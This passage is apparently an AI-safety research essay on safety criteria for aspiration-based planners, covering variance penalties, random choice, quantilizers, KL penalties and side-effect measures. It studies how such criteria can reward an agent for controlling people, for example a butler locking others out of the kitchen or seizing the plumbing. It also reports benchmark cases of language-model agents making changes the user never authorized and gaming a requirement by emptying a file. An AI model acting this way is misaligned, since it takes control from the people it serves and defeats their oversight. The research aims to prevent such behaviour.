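An aspiration-based planner can compute the variance for a few candidate actions and favour those with lower values. This avoids the hard search for the policy with the lowest variance, which is only necessary if the planner must minimize variance.

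### Does low variance lead to extreme policies?

In the basic shopping example, all randomness comes from the planner's own choices. The table compares four policies whose expected totals all lie within the user's limits of 5 to 6 apples for €2 to €4.

| Policy | Expected total | Variance in apples | Variance in euros | Runs inside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way draw | (5, 3) | 9 | 9 | 50% |
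| Orchard first, then a random choice | (5.5, 3) | 3 | 3.25 | 25% |
| Steadiest policy for the centre of the box | (5.5, 3) | 1.125 | 1.375 | 56% |
| Orchard twice | (6, 2) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A planner that minimizes variance goes to the orchard twice. This is the best result for the user, since every run is acceptable. This policy is also a corner of the feasible triangle, so a maximizer with a suitable score would choose it too. The limits allowed many policies, and the safety criterion reduced them to one extremal policy.

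Part of this result is general. Suppose the planner draws between two policies with probabilities p and 1 − p. The variance is then

p · Var₁ + (1 − p) · Var₂ + p(1 − p) · |difference between their expected totals|².

The last term is never negative, so choosing randomly between the two policies can't give a lower variance than the steadier one. Randomizing therefore doesn't help a planner that strictly minimizes variance, unless it needs a mixture to meet the limits. Xia and Yu likewise prove that some deterministic policy with memory always achieves the best value of their combined score.

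But a deterministic policy doesn't have to produce an extreme total. Suppose a grocer sells three apples for €2 per trip. One trip to the grocer and one to the orchard yield six apples for €3, a total that lies inside the feasible triangle and has no variance. This plan therefore scores as well on the criterion as going to the orchard twice.

Unreliable supplies can even make the planner avoid the corner. If an orchard trip yields either no apples or six, with equal probability, two orchard trips have a variance of 18. Tossing a coin between that plan and a single market trip has a variance of 11, and its expected total of (5, 3) is still acceptable. So minimizing variance leads to a corner of the feasible set when the only steady plan is there, which is more likely if the range is narrow or there are few actions.

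### An ordinary target can still reward control

The shopper can only lower its variance by choosing differently among the shops. A more capable planner could also remove the causes of the variation. Suppose a designer wants a butler to pour 125 ml of tea and gives it the score −(v − 125)², where v is the volume in millilitres. The expected score is

−variance of v − (expected v − 125)².

The butler can bring the second term to zero by doing its job. The first term still lowers its score as long as anything can disturb the volume, such as a child who bumps the table or a neighbour whose shower lowers the water pressure. Although 125 ml of tea is ordinary, a volume that never varies is very unusual and could require unusual measures. The butler could improve its score by locking people out of the kitchen, hoarding water or taking over the building's plumbing. For larger tasks, other people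 are often the main source of disturbance, so controlling them raises the score. The same argument applies to scores that don't use a square, because any score with its peak at the target falls when outcomes spread out around it.

A limit on the expected total gives the planner no incentive to keep outcomes predictable, because it constrains only the average. Adding low variance as a safety criterion creates that incentive. A required success rate has a similar effect, but only until the planner reaches that rate.

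The strength of the incentive to take control depends on how the planner uses the variance criterion. Suppose two plans both meet the target, but one leaves a variance of 4 and the other removes the variance by taking control of whatever causes it. A planner that strictly minimizes variance always takes control. The softmin rule chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−β × variance), so the odds in favour of control are exp(4β) to 1.

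| Rule | Odds in favour of taking control | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore variance | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Softmin, β = 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Softmin, β = 1 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| Strict minimization | always | 100% |

A small β makes the incentive mild, but the right β depends on units. If the planner measures the quantity in units half as large, the variance rises to 16 and the odds at β = 0.1 rise to 5 to 1. Repetition is a more serious problem, because a mild preference offers little protection against an irreversible action that stays available. If the choice comes up ten times and control is permanent, the planner will almost certainly take control at some point, as it would if it tossed a coin each time.

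Dima and colleagues warn against choosing the planner's actions solely by minimizing safety criteria. They discuss variance separately, as a matter of performance, so the warning doesn't formally cover it. The butler's incentive to take over the plumbing is a good reason to extend the warning to variance.

### Agents trained to avoid surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose only reward was for making their surroundings predictable. Each agent kept a statistical model of the states it had visited during the current episode. Its reward for reaching a state s was log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the model assigned to s, so familiar states earned more reward than surprising ones. Maximizing this reward amounts to minimizing the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are.

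The agents learned useful skills without any reward for the task. In Tetris, unfinished rows pile up into new patterns, so the agent learned to clear them. After 3,000 rounds of training it no longer lost games, and it performed as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. Agents in the shooting game Doom learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. In a haunted house where enemies chased it, the agent first had to find doors whose positions changed each episode. With an added bonus for exploration, it learned to accept more surprise early on to reach a safe room. This shows that an agent that prefers predictability can still have reason to take disruptive steps in preparation.

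Berseth and colleagues also compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with that of the states a random policy visited. The surprise-minimizing agent's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random policy's in Tetris and 43.1 lower in one of the Doom scenarios, whereas a novelty-seeking agent stayed within 1.5 of the random policy in both. The reduction was only 2.9 in the Atari game Berzerk, where less happens unless the player acts, so surprise-minimizing agents had the most to gain from control where the environment kept changing on its own.

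An agent can also avoid surprise by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tested this in a world with an empty room and a room full of moving particles. The agent saw only a small area around itself and could freeze any particle within view. An agent that minimized surprise in what it saw often hid in the empty room. They then trained an agent to estimate where things were, even when out of sight, and to keep those estimates from changing. This agent searched for the particles and froze them. In a 3D room it froze a bouncing box, and in Doom it turned round and shot monsters. A third agent, rewarded only for gaining information, watched the moving objects but mostly left them alone.

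Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such an agent might trap or destroy living things if someone deployed it near them without safeguards. Several robots trained this way would probably learn to disable each other if placed together, because each would be a source of uncertainty to the rest. The training gave the agent no reason to treat a person differently from a particle, though none of the paper's tests involved living things.

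Later studies show how much the effect of minimizing surprise depends on the environment. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that a surprise-minimizing agent caught randomly moving butterflies, which stopped them from creating new patterns, but stood still in a maze where nothing moved. Their adaptive agent chose before each episode whether to minimize or maximize surprise. It learned which to choose from a signal that grew with the difference between its entropy and a random agent's, which directly rewarded influence over the environment. On a 32-by-32 grid, it settled on minimizing surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a 10-by-10 grid, it settled on avoiding them, because it could raise or lower entropy by about the same amount.

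The effect isn't always large. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) tested several methods on the small grid with 15 training runs each. The surprise-minimizing agent caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, only slightly more than a random walker's 2.29, and almost never found the maze's exit. Their own agent caught 3.47 and, in its best stretch of training, found the exit in 79% of episodes.

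That agent is rewarded mainly for visiting situations it has rarely seen and, secondarily, penalized for actions whose results vary. A gate switches the penalty off when there is still something to learn nearby, so the penalty should apply only in familiar territory. In the tests, the gate switched it off in 70% of training batches with butterflies and 94% of those in the maze, and Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute the agent's behaviour mainly to novelty-seeking. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a variance penalty as a secondary criterion.

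In a closer comparison, Berseth and colleagues added the reward for predictability to an ordinary task reward. A simulated walker then learned faster and fell less often. It learned faster still when they first filled its model of familiar states with eight recordings of walking. Predictability can help with a task when falling or dying is the main source of surprise. But this agent maximized a weighted sum of the two rewards, whereas an aspiration-based planner would use variance only to choose among actions that already meet its limits.

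The planner's criterion is also narrower than the reward in these experiments, because it concerns the variance of a few totals rather than the predictability of everything in view. A shopper that measures apples and euros therefore has no reason to catch butterflies. Berseth and colleagues note that the choice of observations strongly affects the agent's behavior. The planner also has a task to fulfil, so it usually can't retreat to an empty room. Still, the experiments show that agents can discover control as a way to reduce uncertainty without anyone suggesting it. Nobody has measured how often an aspiration-based planner with a mild preference for low variance would do the same.

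### Weakening the incentive

One remedy is to penalize only the variance that the planner adds, by counting changes in the forecast that come from its own random choices and ignoring those that come from the environment. The shopper with the unreliable bicycle would then count only 2 of the 3.25, so it would gain nothing by taking control of the bicycle. But a planner that spent the apple money on lottery tickets would also escape the penalty, because the lottery draw is part of the environment. The remedy also discourages random choice, which is a possible safety measure.

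Alternatively, the planner could compare each plan's variance with a baseline and count only the excess. With a baseline of 4, the two plans are equally good. Choosing the baseline is difficult, though. If the baseline is the butler doing nothing, there is no tea and the volume has no variance, so all the variation in a real cup counts as excess. The user would have to describe a normal way of making tea and use its variance as the baseline.

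A variance ceiling is simpler. The planner must keep the variance below a set value but gains nothing by lowering it further. With a ceiling of 5, both plans in the example are acceptable. With a ceiling of 3, only the plan that takes control is acceptable, so this ceiling is worse than a mild softmin preference. The user therefore needs to know how much variance remains when the job is done in an ordinary, careful way, and to set the ceiling above that.

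Capping variance, unlike minimizing it, allows for randomness. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one whose reward has a mean and variance of 1. If variance is capped at 0.5, a deterministic policy can never take the risky action, but a randomized one can take it up to 29% of the time.

Variance doesn't fit into an aspiration set, because a ceiling on it doesn't give a convex set of expected totals. The expected squared distance from a fixed point fits if each state records the running total. This distance is never smaller than the variance, so a limit on it also limits the variance. Suppose the shopper must keep its expected squared distance from (5.5, 3) below 3. Going to the orchard twice gives 1.25 and the steadiest policy for the centre gives 2.5, so both are allowed. The orchard-first policy gives 6.25 and is ruled out. Recording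 the running total can make the model much larger, especially if amounts are in cents or the run is long.

The most radical remedy is to make the planner indifferent to variance. It then minimizes the distance between the *expected* total and the target, rather than the expected distance between the total and the target. Such a butler is indifferent between always pouring 125 ml and pouring 50 or 200 ml with equal probability, so it would gain nothing by locking people out of the kitchen only to make the volume steadier.

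There are several objections to this design. People usually affect the average outcome as well as the spread. If guests tend to spill tea, they lower the average volume, so the butler still has a reason to keep them away. The butler also still optimizes, because it does whatever brings the expected volume closest to the target. A learning agent may not be indifferent to variance either, since it can estimate the average result of a low-variance action more accurately, and such actions will more often appear to hit the target.

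The same idea applies, more mildly, to an aspiration-based planner without a variance criterion. It gains nothing by moving closer to the middle of an acceptable range, and it can often make up for the guests' spills by pouring a little more. The guests become a problem for it only if they make the range unreachable. But it has no reason to leave people alone either, so if the expected volume is acceptable whether the kitchen door is locked or open, it may lock the door at random.

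## Choosing at random among acceptable actions

When several actions are acceptable, the planner can choose among them at random, and some researchers regard this as a safety measure in itself. These designs use randomness in four ways, for different purposes. The shopper that aims for (5.5, 3) randomizes on the second day only because no single trip produces the right average. A planner can also choose among all acceptable actions with equal probability, or draw from a trusted distribution, such as one based on what careful people usually do. Finally, it can score the actions and add noise to the choice, as the softmin rule does.

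### An even draw from everything acceptable

Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random among adequate actions can be a useful safety measure, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Suppose one plan in a million floods the kitchen and also gets the highest score. A maximizer will always choose that plan, but a planner that picks uniformly at random almost never will.

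The argument fails if harmful actions are common, and Heitzig has conceded that they may be: the unsafe ways to fulfil a goal might not be scarce enough for a random choice to avoid them. If a tenth of the acceptable actions do harm, a planner that makes twenty independent draws has a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

of picking at least one of them. To keep this risk at 1%, at most one acceptable action in 2,000 may be harmful. Drawing a complete plan at the start doesn't help, because 88% of all plans made up of twenty such choices contain a harmful action. The share of harmful actions probably depends on the task. There are many innocent ways to make tea, but most plans that would end an epidemic within a month might involve coercion.

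The result of an even draw, like the volume of acceptable policies, depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If nine acceptable actions leave the kitchen door open and one locks it, the probability of a locked door is 10%. Listing eleven ways of locking it instead of one raises that probability to 55%.

Heitzig adds that choosing uniformly at random among all policies that fulfil a goal may be intractable when a task has many steps, unless the planner can do so one step at a time. Dima and colleagues' algorithm works step by step, but its choices aren't uniform because they have to keep the expected total on target. Heitzig therefore wants safety criteria to guide the choice instead of leaving it entirely to chance.

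### Quantilizers and their bound

A planner can avoid the problem of listing by drawing from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability that reflects how normal it is. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this idea into the quantilizer, which ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under γ, and draws from these in proportion to γ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

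Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/q times likelier, and the rest get probability zero. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action's probability rises by less.) Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, we have

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which nobody needs to know but which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

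expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under γ.

If 1 in 10,000 actions drawn from the base distribution is harmful and q is 1%, the quantilizer picks a harmful action at most 1 time in 100. It reaches this limit when all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. For example, if there are 10,000 equally likely actions and one is harmful, the quantilizer draws from the best 100 and picks the harmful one at most 1% of the time. A maximizer always picks the harmful action if it has the highest score.

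No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The guarantee has to hold for every kind of harm, including harm that only a single action causes, so no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. A planner maximizes its expected score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

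A planner with an acceptable range can get the same kind of guarantee without ranking actions. It can draw actions from γ and reject the unacceptable ones until it gets an acceptable one. Its expected harm is then at most 1/q times that of normal behaviour, where q is the share of normal behaviour that is acceptable. If people make tea within ten minutes 80% of the time, a butler with that limit causes at most 1.25 times as much expected harm as they do. If the limit is two minutes and people meet it once in a thousand attempts, the factor is 1,000. A demanding aspiration therefore weakens the guarantee even if its upper and lower limits look moderate.

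The base distribution can also make the planner less likely to delegate its task to a maximizer. As MIRI points out, building a maximizer can be an effective way to satisfice. But if people rarely build maximizers, a quantilizer rarely does either.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies random choice to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If the threshold is 0.8 and 5 of 50 such states are corrupt, with a true reward of zero, the average true reward is at least 0.8 × 45/50 = 0.72. A maximizer may choose a corrupt state every time and get no true reward. The bound is much weaker if the agent has to travel between rewarding states, because it spends only a little of its time in them. Random choice also fails if corrupt states have far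 higher observed rewards than ordinary ones and the threshold is so high that only corrupt states pass. An upper limit on the observed reward, as in a two-sided aspiration, would exclude those states.

### What the base distribution has to provide

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it is only reassuring if actions drawn from that distribution do little harm. Data about people's behaviour may not show how much harm it causes, especially if the harm is rare or delayed. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The benefits and harms may balance out when people act, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

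Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this problem precise by splitting the true value of an action into the score and an unmodelled part. Suppose the unmodelled part averages at least −k under the base distribution and is never greater than c. Then

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

If the score leaves out only harms, c is zero and we get the usual bound. But suppose people always wipe the counter after making tea, which is worth 1 point that the score leaves out. The quickest 1% of ways to make tea could each do a net 99 points of unmodelled harm, and the average of the unmodelled part would still be zero, since 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. A quantilizer with q = 1% would choose only from these harmful ways.

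Carey proves that if unmodelled benefits can be unlimited but unmodelled losses can't, either pure imitation or pure maximization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If both can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Under Carey's assumptions, any rule that sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take can do unlimited harm. This includes choosing uniformly at random from all acceptable actions, unless the demonstrators sometimes take each of them.

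Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car had to reach a finish line but was scored on moving right, a hopping robot had to travel but was scored on leaning forward, and a pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Trained maximizers exploited the score in all three tasks and achieved worse true results than the quantilizers. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 1%, clearly beat simple imitation of human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the guaranteed bound, so the bound doesn't explain where quantilizers did well.

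Choosing q is another difficulty. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization of an imperfect objective becomes harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. A planner that stops a little short of the maximum may still optimize too far. Using a quantilizer doesn't require locating that point, because its bound on harm is calculated from the harm that the base distribution does. But the user still has to estimate that harm to choose a safe q.

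### Long plans

If a quantilizer makes a fresh choice at each step, the increases in probability multiply across steps. Suppose people close the kitchen window, turn on the gas before looking for matches, and leave the room, each independently with a probability of 10%. They do all three 1 time in 1,000. If each action speeds up the work, a quantilizer with q = 10% can do all three every time, because it can make each one up to ten times likelier. The harmful combination then becomes 1,000 times likelier.

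If the quantilizer instead ranks complete three-step plans and draws from the best 10%, the combination can happen at most 1% of the time. But this requires a base distribution over whole plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The quantilizer can avoid listing them all by sampling plans from the base distribution and ranking the sample. It needs many samples when q is very small, since on average only one in every 1/q sampled plans belongs to the top fraction.

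The calculation is much easier if harm adds up from step to step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes this assumption by treating the unknown harm as a penalty term in the reward function. The resulting policy needs no memory and is computable in polynomial time. The penalty depends only on the current state and action, so it covers the gas leak only if the state records that the window is closed and the gas is on.

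### Noise as a hedge against a wrong score

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives another argument for randomness. It trains an agent to maximize

expected reward + α · H, with H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. The entropy H is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α determines how much randomness is worth. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). This is the softmin rule if we treat the loss as a negative reward and set β = 1/α. So although a planner that uses the softmin rule doesn't always take the action with the lowest loss, its policy still maximizes something, namely a weighted sum of low expected loss and randomness.

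Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this sum is also a worst case. For every policy, it equals the lowest expected reward that an adversary could cause by replacing the reward function with one from a certain set. Maximizing the sum therefore protects the agent against all altered rewards in the set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, obtain a version that is easier to interpret by measuring randomness relative to a reference policy. If the reference is an even draw from n actions and there is one decision, the set contains every altered reward r′ for which

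the average over all actions of exp(β(r(a) − r′(a))) is at most 1.

With ten actions and β = 1, for example, the adversary can lower one action's reward by 2 points only if it raises others, such as by raising all nine by about 1.24 points each. No alteration in the set lowers any action's reward by more than (ln n)/β, which is about 2.3 points here.

This leaves out the mistakes that matter most for safety. If one of the ten actions would cause an unforeseen disaster worth −1,000 points, the true reward is far outside the set. The user could enlarge the set by lowering β to 0.0023, but a difference of 100 points between two actions would then change the odds by only 26%, so the score would have almost no influence. The set also excludes losses common to all the acceptable actions, which no method of choosing among them could avoid.

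Eysenbach and Levine concluded that an agent trained in this way isn't robust with respect to its original reward function, and similar plots suggested that more regularization could make robustness worse. Brekelmans and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on both points using their version of the set. In the example, the set includes the original reward because the average is exactly 1 when nothing changes.

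Adding noise to a planner's choices doesn't automatically protect it against wrong transition probabilities. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem covers such errors only if the agent trains on a pessimistic reward, which contains the logarithm of the original reward and a bonus for visiting states where the environment is unpredictable. That bonus conflicts with a preference for low variance.

Their experiments show why variety can still help. They trained two agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot, then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent used many routes and often got past it. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers moved the hole in the worst direction they could find. Both agents could handle small shifts, only the maximum-entropy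 agent could handle shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither could handle larger ones.

In these tasks, a failed attempt does no lasting damage. An earlier argument in Eysenbach and Levine's *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) also assumes this. It concerns an agent that doesn't know which action is right and can keep trying. In one example, a physician prescribes one treatment after another until the patient recovers. The policy with the lowest expected number of attempts chooses each treatment with probability proportional to √p, where p is the probability that the treatment is the right one. With two treatments whose probabilities are 80% and 20%, it chooses them two thirds and one third of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. A policy that always prescribes the likelier treatment never cures the 20% of patients who need the other one.

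However, a physician who remembers which treatments have failed needs only 1.2 attempts on average, without randomizing. A policy that eventually tries every treatment will also try any that would kill the patient. Randomizing is therefore useful for finding an action that works, but a poor choice when there is an action the planner must never take.

### Staying close to a default policy

Instead of drawing from a base distribution, a planner can use the distance from a default policy π⁰ as a safety criterion. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the default from people or other agents that perform similar tasks. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

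KL(π, π⁰) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π⁰(a)),

and add up the expected divergence over the steps that remain. Since the planner rates candidates before it calculates their probabilities, they use an estimate such as 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of metrics. With two metrics, an action that the default policy takes 25% of the time adds nothing to the divergence at the current step, one that it takes 1% of the time adds ln 25 ≈ 3.2, and one that it never takes adds an infinite amount.

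KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of a rare action changes a lot. Suppose the default policy starts a fire one time in a million, and the planner copies it except that it starts a fire 1% of the time. A fire is now 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 1% can have a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, but it never makes any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the default policy.

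The table compares three limits on how far a planner may move from its default. A quantilizer with q = 1% meets all of them. The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/π⁰(a) − 1, penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does.

| Limit | Highest possible probability of a harm that the default causes 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times likelier | 1% |
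| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 10% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 57% |

Whether a planner exploits this gap depends on how much it can gain from rare actions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study agents that maximize a reward containing an error while a KL penalty keeps them close to a default policy. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, the agent can get an arbitrarily high reward while diverging very little from the default policy and making no real improvement on it.

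For example, suppose that errors of at least R points occur with probability 1/R under the default policy. An agent that takes an action with a million-point error 1% of the time gains 10,000 points on average, with a divergence of 0.08. If the probability were e^(−R) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10,000. Kwa and co-authors tested existing reward models for language models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so the failure does not always happen, but it is a possibility to check for. Upper limits on the metrics also limit what an aspiration-based planner can gain from errors in them. But if the planner adds the KL term to other safety scores, an unbounded error in one of those scores can have the same effect.

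The default policy can also be less trustworthy than the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines a default that is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Such a predictor remains uncertain about unfamiliar situations. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, once something unprecedented has happened, the person would start behaving strangely and never stop. An agent that does exactly this has a total divergence from the default of at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however long it continues, because after a few strange actions the predictor assigns high probability to more of them. Once a planner has used enough of its KL budget to start behaving strangely, it can therefore continue with little further divergence. Using the same predictor as the base distribution over long plans would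 also undermine a quantilizer.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), recommend a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent's policy and the default. It captures cases where a small change in behaviour, such as leaving a stove on once, leads to very different situations. They prove a lower bound on true performance when the reward correlates with the true goal under the default policy. In realistic tests, including training a language model, they report better results than with the usual KL penalty on actions. However, even a chi-squared limit allows more harm than a cap on how much more likely each action may become, as the table shows, and no measure of distance can correct a harmful default policy.

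### Precision, noise and low variance

Some actions are safe only if the planner performs them in one particular way. A robot butler can choose freely between two kinds of tea, but it shouldn't vary the angle at which it carries a boiling kettle. Small risks also add up. If noise causes a serious slip in 0.1% of movements, a task with 1,000 movements goes wrong 63% of the time. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found that in a range of control problems, rewarding entropy can steer training away from the precise policies a task needs, and that methods without the entropy reward can succeed where maximum-entropy methods fail.

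A good maximum-entropy policy acts less randomly where precision matters. Eysenbach and Levine demonstrate this in a navigation task with penalized regions near the start. Their agent moved precisely until it had passed these regions and then varied its route, which often took it around a new obstacle. An ordinary agent with noise added to its movements could also get around the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized regions. But the maximum-entropy agent is careful near those regions only because entering them lowers its reward. It has no reason to be more precise near a danger that the reward leaves out, and such dangers are the main reason for adding randomness.

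Randomness and low variance conflict only when the random choice affects the totals. Suppose the shopper tosses a coin each day to choose between the orchard, which sells three apples for €1, and the grocer, which sells three for €2. It always gets six apples for €2 to €4, so every run is acceptable, and the variance is only 0.5. The three-way draw from earlier varies far more because it mixes plans with very different totals. If there are several equally good ways to do a job, a planner can therefore choose among them quite unpredictably and still get a reliable result.

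How much random choice helps depends on the kind of harm. If the path to the orchard crosses a meadow that no metric records, the coin-tossing shopper crosses it once per run on average instead of twice, which halves the wear on the grass. But if a single crossing is enough to drive away the birds that nest there, tossing a coin each day only lowers the probability of losing them from 100% to 75%.

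## Limiting disruption to the surroundings

A planner that fulfils its aspiration still has no reason to spare things that no metric records, such as a meadow. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language-model agents, using 11 models, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made a change that the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Many of the requests were ambiguous, and the agent should have asked the user to clarify first. On the unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

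*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger agents on coding tasks that had already led weaker ones to cause harm. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing that harm. One task asked for a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without appending the same text twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the file it had copied from.

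The researchers had to define damage to the surroundings separately for each task before they could count it. A general safety criterion can't rely on a list of forbidden effects, because nobody could write a complete one. Some proposed criteria measure how much the planner could change, and others measure how much it does change.

### Disordering potential

Dima and colleagues define the disordering potential of a state as the highest entropy that any policy could give the future sequence of states. The planner uses this value to estimate how much chaos it could cause if it malfunctioned, and prefers actions that lead to states where the value is low. It doesn't follow the entropy-maximizing policy itself.

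The calculation works backwards from the end of the run. Let H(s) be the disordering potential of state s, and H(s, a) the largest entropy still possible when the planner takes action a. Then

H(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( −log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′) ),

H(s) = the largest value of Σₐ p(a) · ( −log p(a) + H(s, a) ) over all action probabilities p,

with H = 0 at the end of a run. Raising p(a) a little changes the second sum at the rate H(s, a) − log p(a) − 1. At the maximum this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would increase the sum. So p(a) is proportional to exp(H(s, a)). If Z is the sum of these exponentials, −log p(a) + H(s, a) equals log Z for every action, and therefore

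H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a)).

When the result of every action is certain, this formula counts possible futures. Suppose the butler passes three doors and can lock each one or leave it open. At the third door it has two possible futures, at the second 2 + 2 = 4, and at the first 4 + 4 = 8. Its disordering potential at the first door is log 8, or about 2.1. With a master key to 20 doors it would be log 2²⁰, or about 13.9, so the criterion favours leaving the master key on its hook.

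The formula doesn't quite match the definition, because it counts actions separately even when they lead to the same state. If the butler can turn each key with either hand, there are three options per door and the formula gives log 27, although the doors can end up in only eight ways. Merging actions with identical results fixes this when results are certain.

Chance causes a different problem, because a butler that controls nothing and can only watch a draw with eight equally likely results also has a potential of log 8. Empowerment, an older measure of control, avoids this. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the highest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, so it counts only the unpredictability that the actions account for. It is zero for the butler watching the draw.

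A more serious flaw is that any state that ends the run has a potential of 0, the best possible value, whether the tea has been made or the kitchen has burned down. Under the softmin rule, an action that leaves N possible futures has a probability proportional to N^(−β) when results are certain. With 20 yes-or-no choices left, an action that ends the run is about a million times as likely as one that keeps all the choices open if β = 1, but only twice as likely if β = 0.05. A value of β that is mild for a short task can therefore amount to strict minimization in a long one.

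The aspiration set gives some protection, since a planner that stops too early misses its target. But if the kettle works 98% of the time and the user asks for a success rate of 95%, then in about 3% of runs the butler can still choose a dead end before making any tea.

### The planner's power over the metrics

The SatisfIA project's software package *webppl-agents-satisfia* has an aspiration-based planner and includes a criterion for the planner's "power". This is the squared width of the range of totals the planner could still achieve.

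Suppose the market is the only shop and the bicycle breaks down on half of all market trips. On the second day, a planner with a working bicycle can aim for anything from zero to four apples, so its power is 4² = 16. With a broken bicycle, its power is 0. Resting on the first day keeps its power at 16, while going to the market reduces it to 8 on average. The criterion favours the market trip because the trip may break the bicycle.

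Reducing power also takes away the freedom that an aspiration is supposed to provide. A target of two apples is in the middle of a range from zero to four, but if the range shrinks to zero to two, the planner has to maximize to meet the target. The measure covers only influence on the metrics, so if none of them records money and a butler obtains the household's bank card, the measure doesn't count this as a gain in power. It also ignores how much power other people have, which a later criterion measures directly.

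### Distance between the first and last states

Terminal state distance, another criterion from the project, rates the expected result of a plan instead of the planner's abilities. It is the average distance between the state in which a run ends and the state s₀ in which it started:

TSD = Σₛ P(the run ends in s) · d(s, s₀).

The probabilities come from the planner's own policy, and the designer chooses the distance d. For example, d could count the things in the kitchen that have changed. Making tea changes the cup and the water tank, so the distance is 2. If the butler also leaves the counter dirty, the distance rises to 3. The two unavoidable changes raise the loss of every tea-making plan equally, so they cancel out in the softmin rule, and the odds in favour of wiping the counter are exp(β) to 1.

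The criterion goes wrong when other people change things. If a guest comes in and eats a slice of cake, the distance rises to 3 even when the butler wipes the counter. The butler can hold it at 2 by keeping the guest out. The designer also has to decide how much worse a broken cup is than a dirty counter.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by what the agent can no longer bring about. A simple version of this idea penalizes an agent that can't return to a baseline state. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since either makes the return impossible. Their measure, relative reachability, looks at all n states instead:

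d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s, which is 0 if the agent can't get there and closer to 1 the sooner it can. Take a room with three vases, each either whole or broken, and ignore travel time. There are eight states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vases are whole. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. The measure distinguishes between small and large accidents, but each further broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before.

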